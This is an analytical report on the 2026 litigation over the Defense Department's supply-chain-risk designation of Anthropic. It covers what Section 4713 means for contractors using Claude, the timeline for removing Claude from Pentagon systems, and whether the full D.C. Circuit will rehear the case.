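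Because of the D.C. Circuit's judgment, the contractor now has to replace Claude in the tracking system. Section 4713 lets the Department exclude Anthropic from subcontracts under which Anthropic would perform work for the Department, and supplying the model inside a Navy system is the clearest example. The contractor may keep using Claude for its accounts, because Section 4713 does not cover a contractor's private business and Judge Lin canceled the ban that did. It could probably also sell a version of the system with Claude to the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, since Hegseth's designation covers only his own Department.

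The two courts' temporary orders had produced the same split in April, when MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

The law firms' spring guidance is consistent with this answer but does not cover every detail. The powers over subcontracts that Venable described in March would apply to the tracking system but not the accounts. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic Litigation Update*, written after the March injunction, describes the designation as effectively a debarment and stresses the limits of Section 3252 as a policy tool. Both appeared before the D.C. Circuit read Section 4713 broadly, so neither is a definitive guide to that law.

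Other uses are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to write some of the code for the tracking system, but the finished product does not contain Claude. The engineer is using Claude in work for the Pentagon, though paying for an ordinary subscription does not look much like hiring Anthropic as a subcontractor. The trade associations complained in court that their members did not know how to treat such code. A similar problem can arise if the company uses Claude to prepare cost reports that its Navy contract requires. Using another model is safer in both cases.

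The company also has to read its contracts, because the Department told officials in its removal memo to write the restriction into "all current and future contracts" with defense companies. A company that signs a broad version of that clause may take on obligations to the Navy beyond those in Section 4713.

Some news reports overstate the restriction. In August, MeriTalk wrote that defense contractors had to remove all Anthropic software from their networks "under the president's directive". But that directive applied to federal agencies, and Judge Lin had blocked it. Vincent (2026) writes in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that the label "functionally bars" contractors from commercial business with Anthropic. That was true of Hegseth's post but not of the surviving designation.

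A cautious contractor might stop using Claude for its accounting anyway. Switching accounting tools costs little compared with losing a Navy contract, and if the Navy chose another company, the contractor could never be sure why. Some of the secondary boycott may therefore continue in practice even though it has no legal force.

### How the Department removed Claude

Judge Lin's August order dates the removal memo to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's summary of the D.C. Circuit's opinion gives March 6. The Department may have issued two documents, or the courts may have dated the same one differently. The 180 days would have ended on September 1 or 2.

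MeriTalk gives a later deadline of September 29, exactly 180 days after Judge Lin's injunction took effect on April 2. The injunction barred the Department from keeping in place any instruction that carried out the Section 3252 designation or the Hegseth Directive. The Department may therefore have issued a new removal order that relied only on Section 4713, which would have restarted the 180-day period. This is a guess based on the dates, but it would explain both the later deadline and how the removal could continue lawfully, since Judge Lin later held that the Department's original orders to drop Claude violated Section 558.

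Michael told reporters that the Department had moved about 90 percent of this work to other models by September 10, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for sorting and analyzing intelligence, had moved "months ago". Maven was probably one of the harder systems to change, because Claude was built into a product that the military was already using in operations.

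The Department then stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products, the BBC reported on October 5. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC story, says the Department had planned to stop by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems. Hegseth's six-month limit had run out on August 27, so the Department kept using a supplier it called an unacceptable threat for some weeks past his deadline.

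Michael said the change had "been great". He said people who use Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He has an obvious interest in saying so. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform, rather than the replacement models, because staff could not build agents on it or connect the AI to their email.

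Michael also gave a reason for the change that was unrelated to sabotage. He said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model can change every month. That is a good reason to add suppliers, but not to exclude one of the leading ones.

The Department had already done most of the work of removing Claude before the D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25. It could have removed Claude from its own systems without a designation, as Anthropic had always conceded. The ruling matters more for contractors, whose use of Claude the Department could not have controlled as easily without the designation, and for any future supplier that refuses a contract term.

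The National Security Agency's (NSA) reported use of Mythos may have been an exception to the removal. Such an exception would not have violated the Section 4713 designation. Under the statute, an agency "may" exclude a supplier after making the required findings, so Hegseth can allow a use he finds valuable. It is unclear whether the NSA was still using Mythos in October.

### Whether civilian agencies went back to Claude

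Civilian agencies have been free to use Claude since April 2. Judge Lin ordered the government to report by April 6 on what it had done to comply. According to the government's lawyers, Anthropic still had its federal contracts in the summer.

None of this shows how many agencies resumed using Claude. The injunction lifted a ban but did not require anyone to use the product. An agency that had found a replacement in March had little reason to change again, particularly if its leader had publicly announced that he was dropping Anthropic on the President's orders, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had on X. Some agencies may also have waited to see whether the injunction would last.

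### Where the appeals stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

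The government's appeal of the March injunction, No. 26-2011, has been on hold in the Ninth Circuit since April. Both sides wanted to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule. The Ninth Circuit told the government to file a motion within 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case was resolved. If the September 25 judgment resolved the case, the deadline was October 16, but Anthropic's petition arguably kept the case open.

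That appeal probably no longer matters much, because it concerns a temporary order that Judge Lin has since replaced with a permanent one. The government would have to overturn the August judgment to restore the President's order or the Section 3252 designation.

The government normally has 60 days to appeal a judgment, and in this case that period ended on October 26. It is unclear whether the government appealed. The Clearinghouse's summary of the California case, updated on October 19, mentions only the appeal of the March injunction. If the government let the deadline pass, Anthropic's victory in California is final, and the boycott would not return even if Anthropic lost completely in the D.C. Circuit.

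A settlement could end both cases sooner, but Vincent wrote on October 21 that Anthropic and the Department were still at an impasse.

### Will the full D.C. Circuit rehear the case?

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will likely agree to a rehearing. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which, he writes, the full court reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch.

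The recent votes give his argument some support. In April 2025, the full court voted 7 to 4 to restore two board members whom Trump had fired, reversing an earlier ruling for the President, Fox News reported. That December, it agreed to rehear a case about mass layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (Foretek, 2025, *DC Circ. Grants En Banc Hearing On CFPB Layoff Plan*). In June 2026, it granted another rehearing, this time at the request of Trump's opponents.

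The D.C. Circuit's June order, *In re* (2026), also lists the court's 11 judges. If all of them take part, Anthropic needs six votes. All seven judges who voted against Trump in the 2025 firings case are still on the court. One of them, Judge Garcia, wrote the *Hesai* opinion on due process. Judge Henderson voted with the minority in the firings case but has dissented in Anthropic's favor.

Anthropic also has a good argument that the case is important enough for a rehearing. Vincent reports that 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting one on October 20. They included Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, and two former national security advisors, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. The officials pointed out that the panel's decision applies nationwide because only the D.C. Circuit hears these challenges, and wrote that "no other court can revisit it."

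If the panel misread Section 4713, the full D.C. Circuit may be the only court likely to correct the error. The Supreme Court could also do so, but the justices often wait until appeals courts disagree about a law before they take a case, and Section 4713 gives no other appeals court a chance to disagree.

Morse's prediction is also open to doubt. His three cases are ones the full court chose to rehear, so they are little evidence of how often it refuses. Appeals courts deny the great majority of petitions for rehearing by the full court, including many from people who lost to the government. Lawfare reports that in May 2025, in litigation over Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, the full court refused to disturb part of a panel ruling that favored the administration. The administration was firing hundreds of the broadcaster's contractors at the time.

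A judge who thinks Trump may not fire the members of an independent board might still hesitate to tell the Pentagon which software is safe for its networks. The conflict with Judge Lin's ruling, which Anthropic stresses in its petition, carries limited weight because the federal rules count conflicts with the Supreme Court or another appeals court as grounds for a rehearing, but not conflicts with a trial judge. *Hesai* should help Anthropic more, because one purpose of a full-court rehearing is to keep a court's own decisions consistent.

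Anthropic's chances of winning a rehearing look much better than an ordinary petitioner's, though "likely" may be a little strong. Winning one would not end the case. In the firings case, the Supreme Court let Trump keep the two board members out of office less than two months after the full court had restored them. A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment but would not suspend the designation. Unless the judges also granted a stay, the company with the submarine-tracking system would have to keep Claude out of that system until they ruled.
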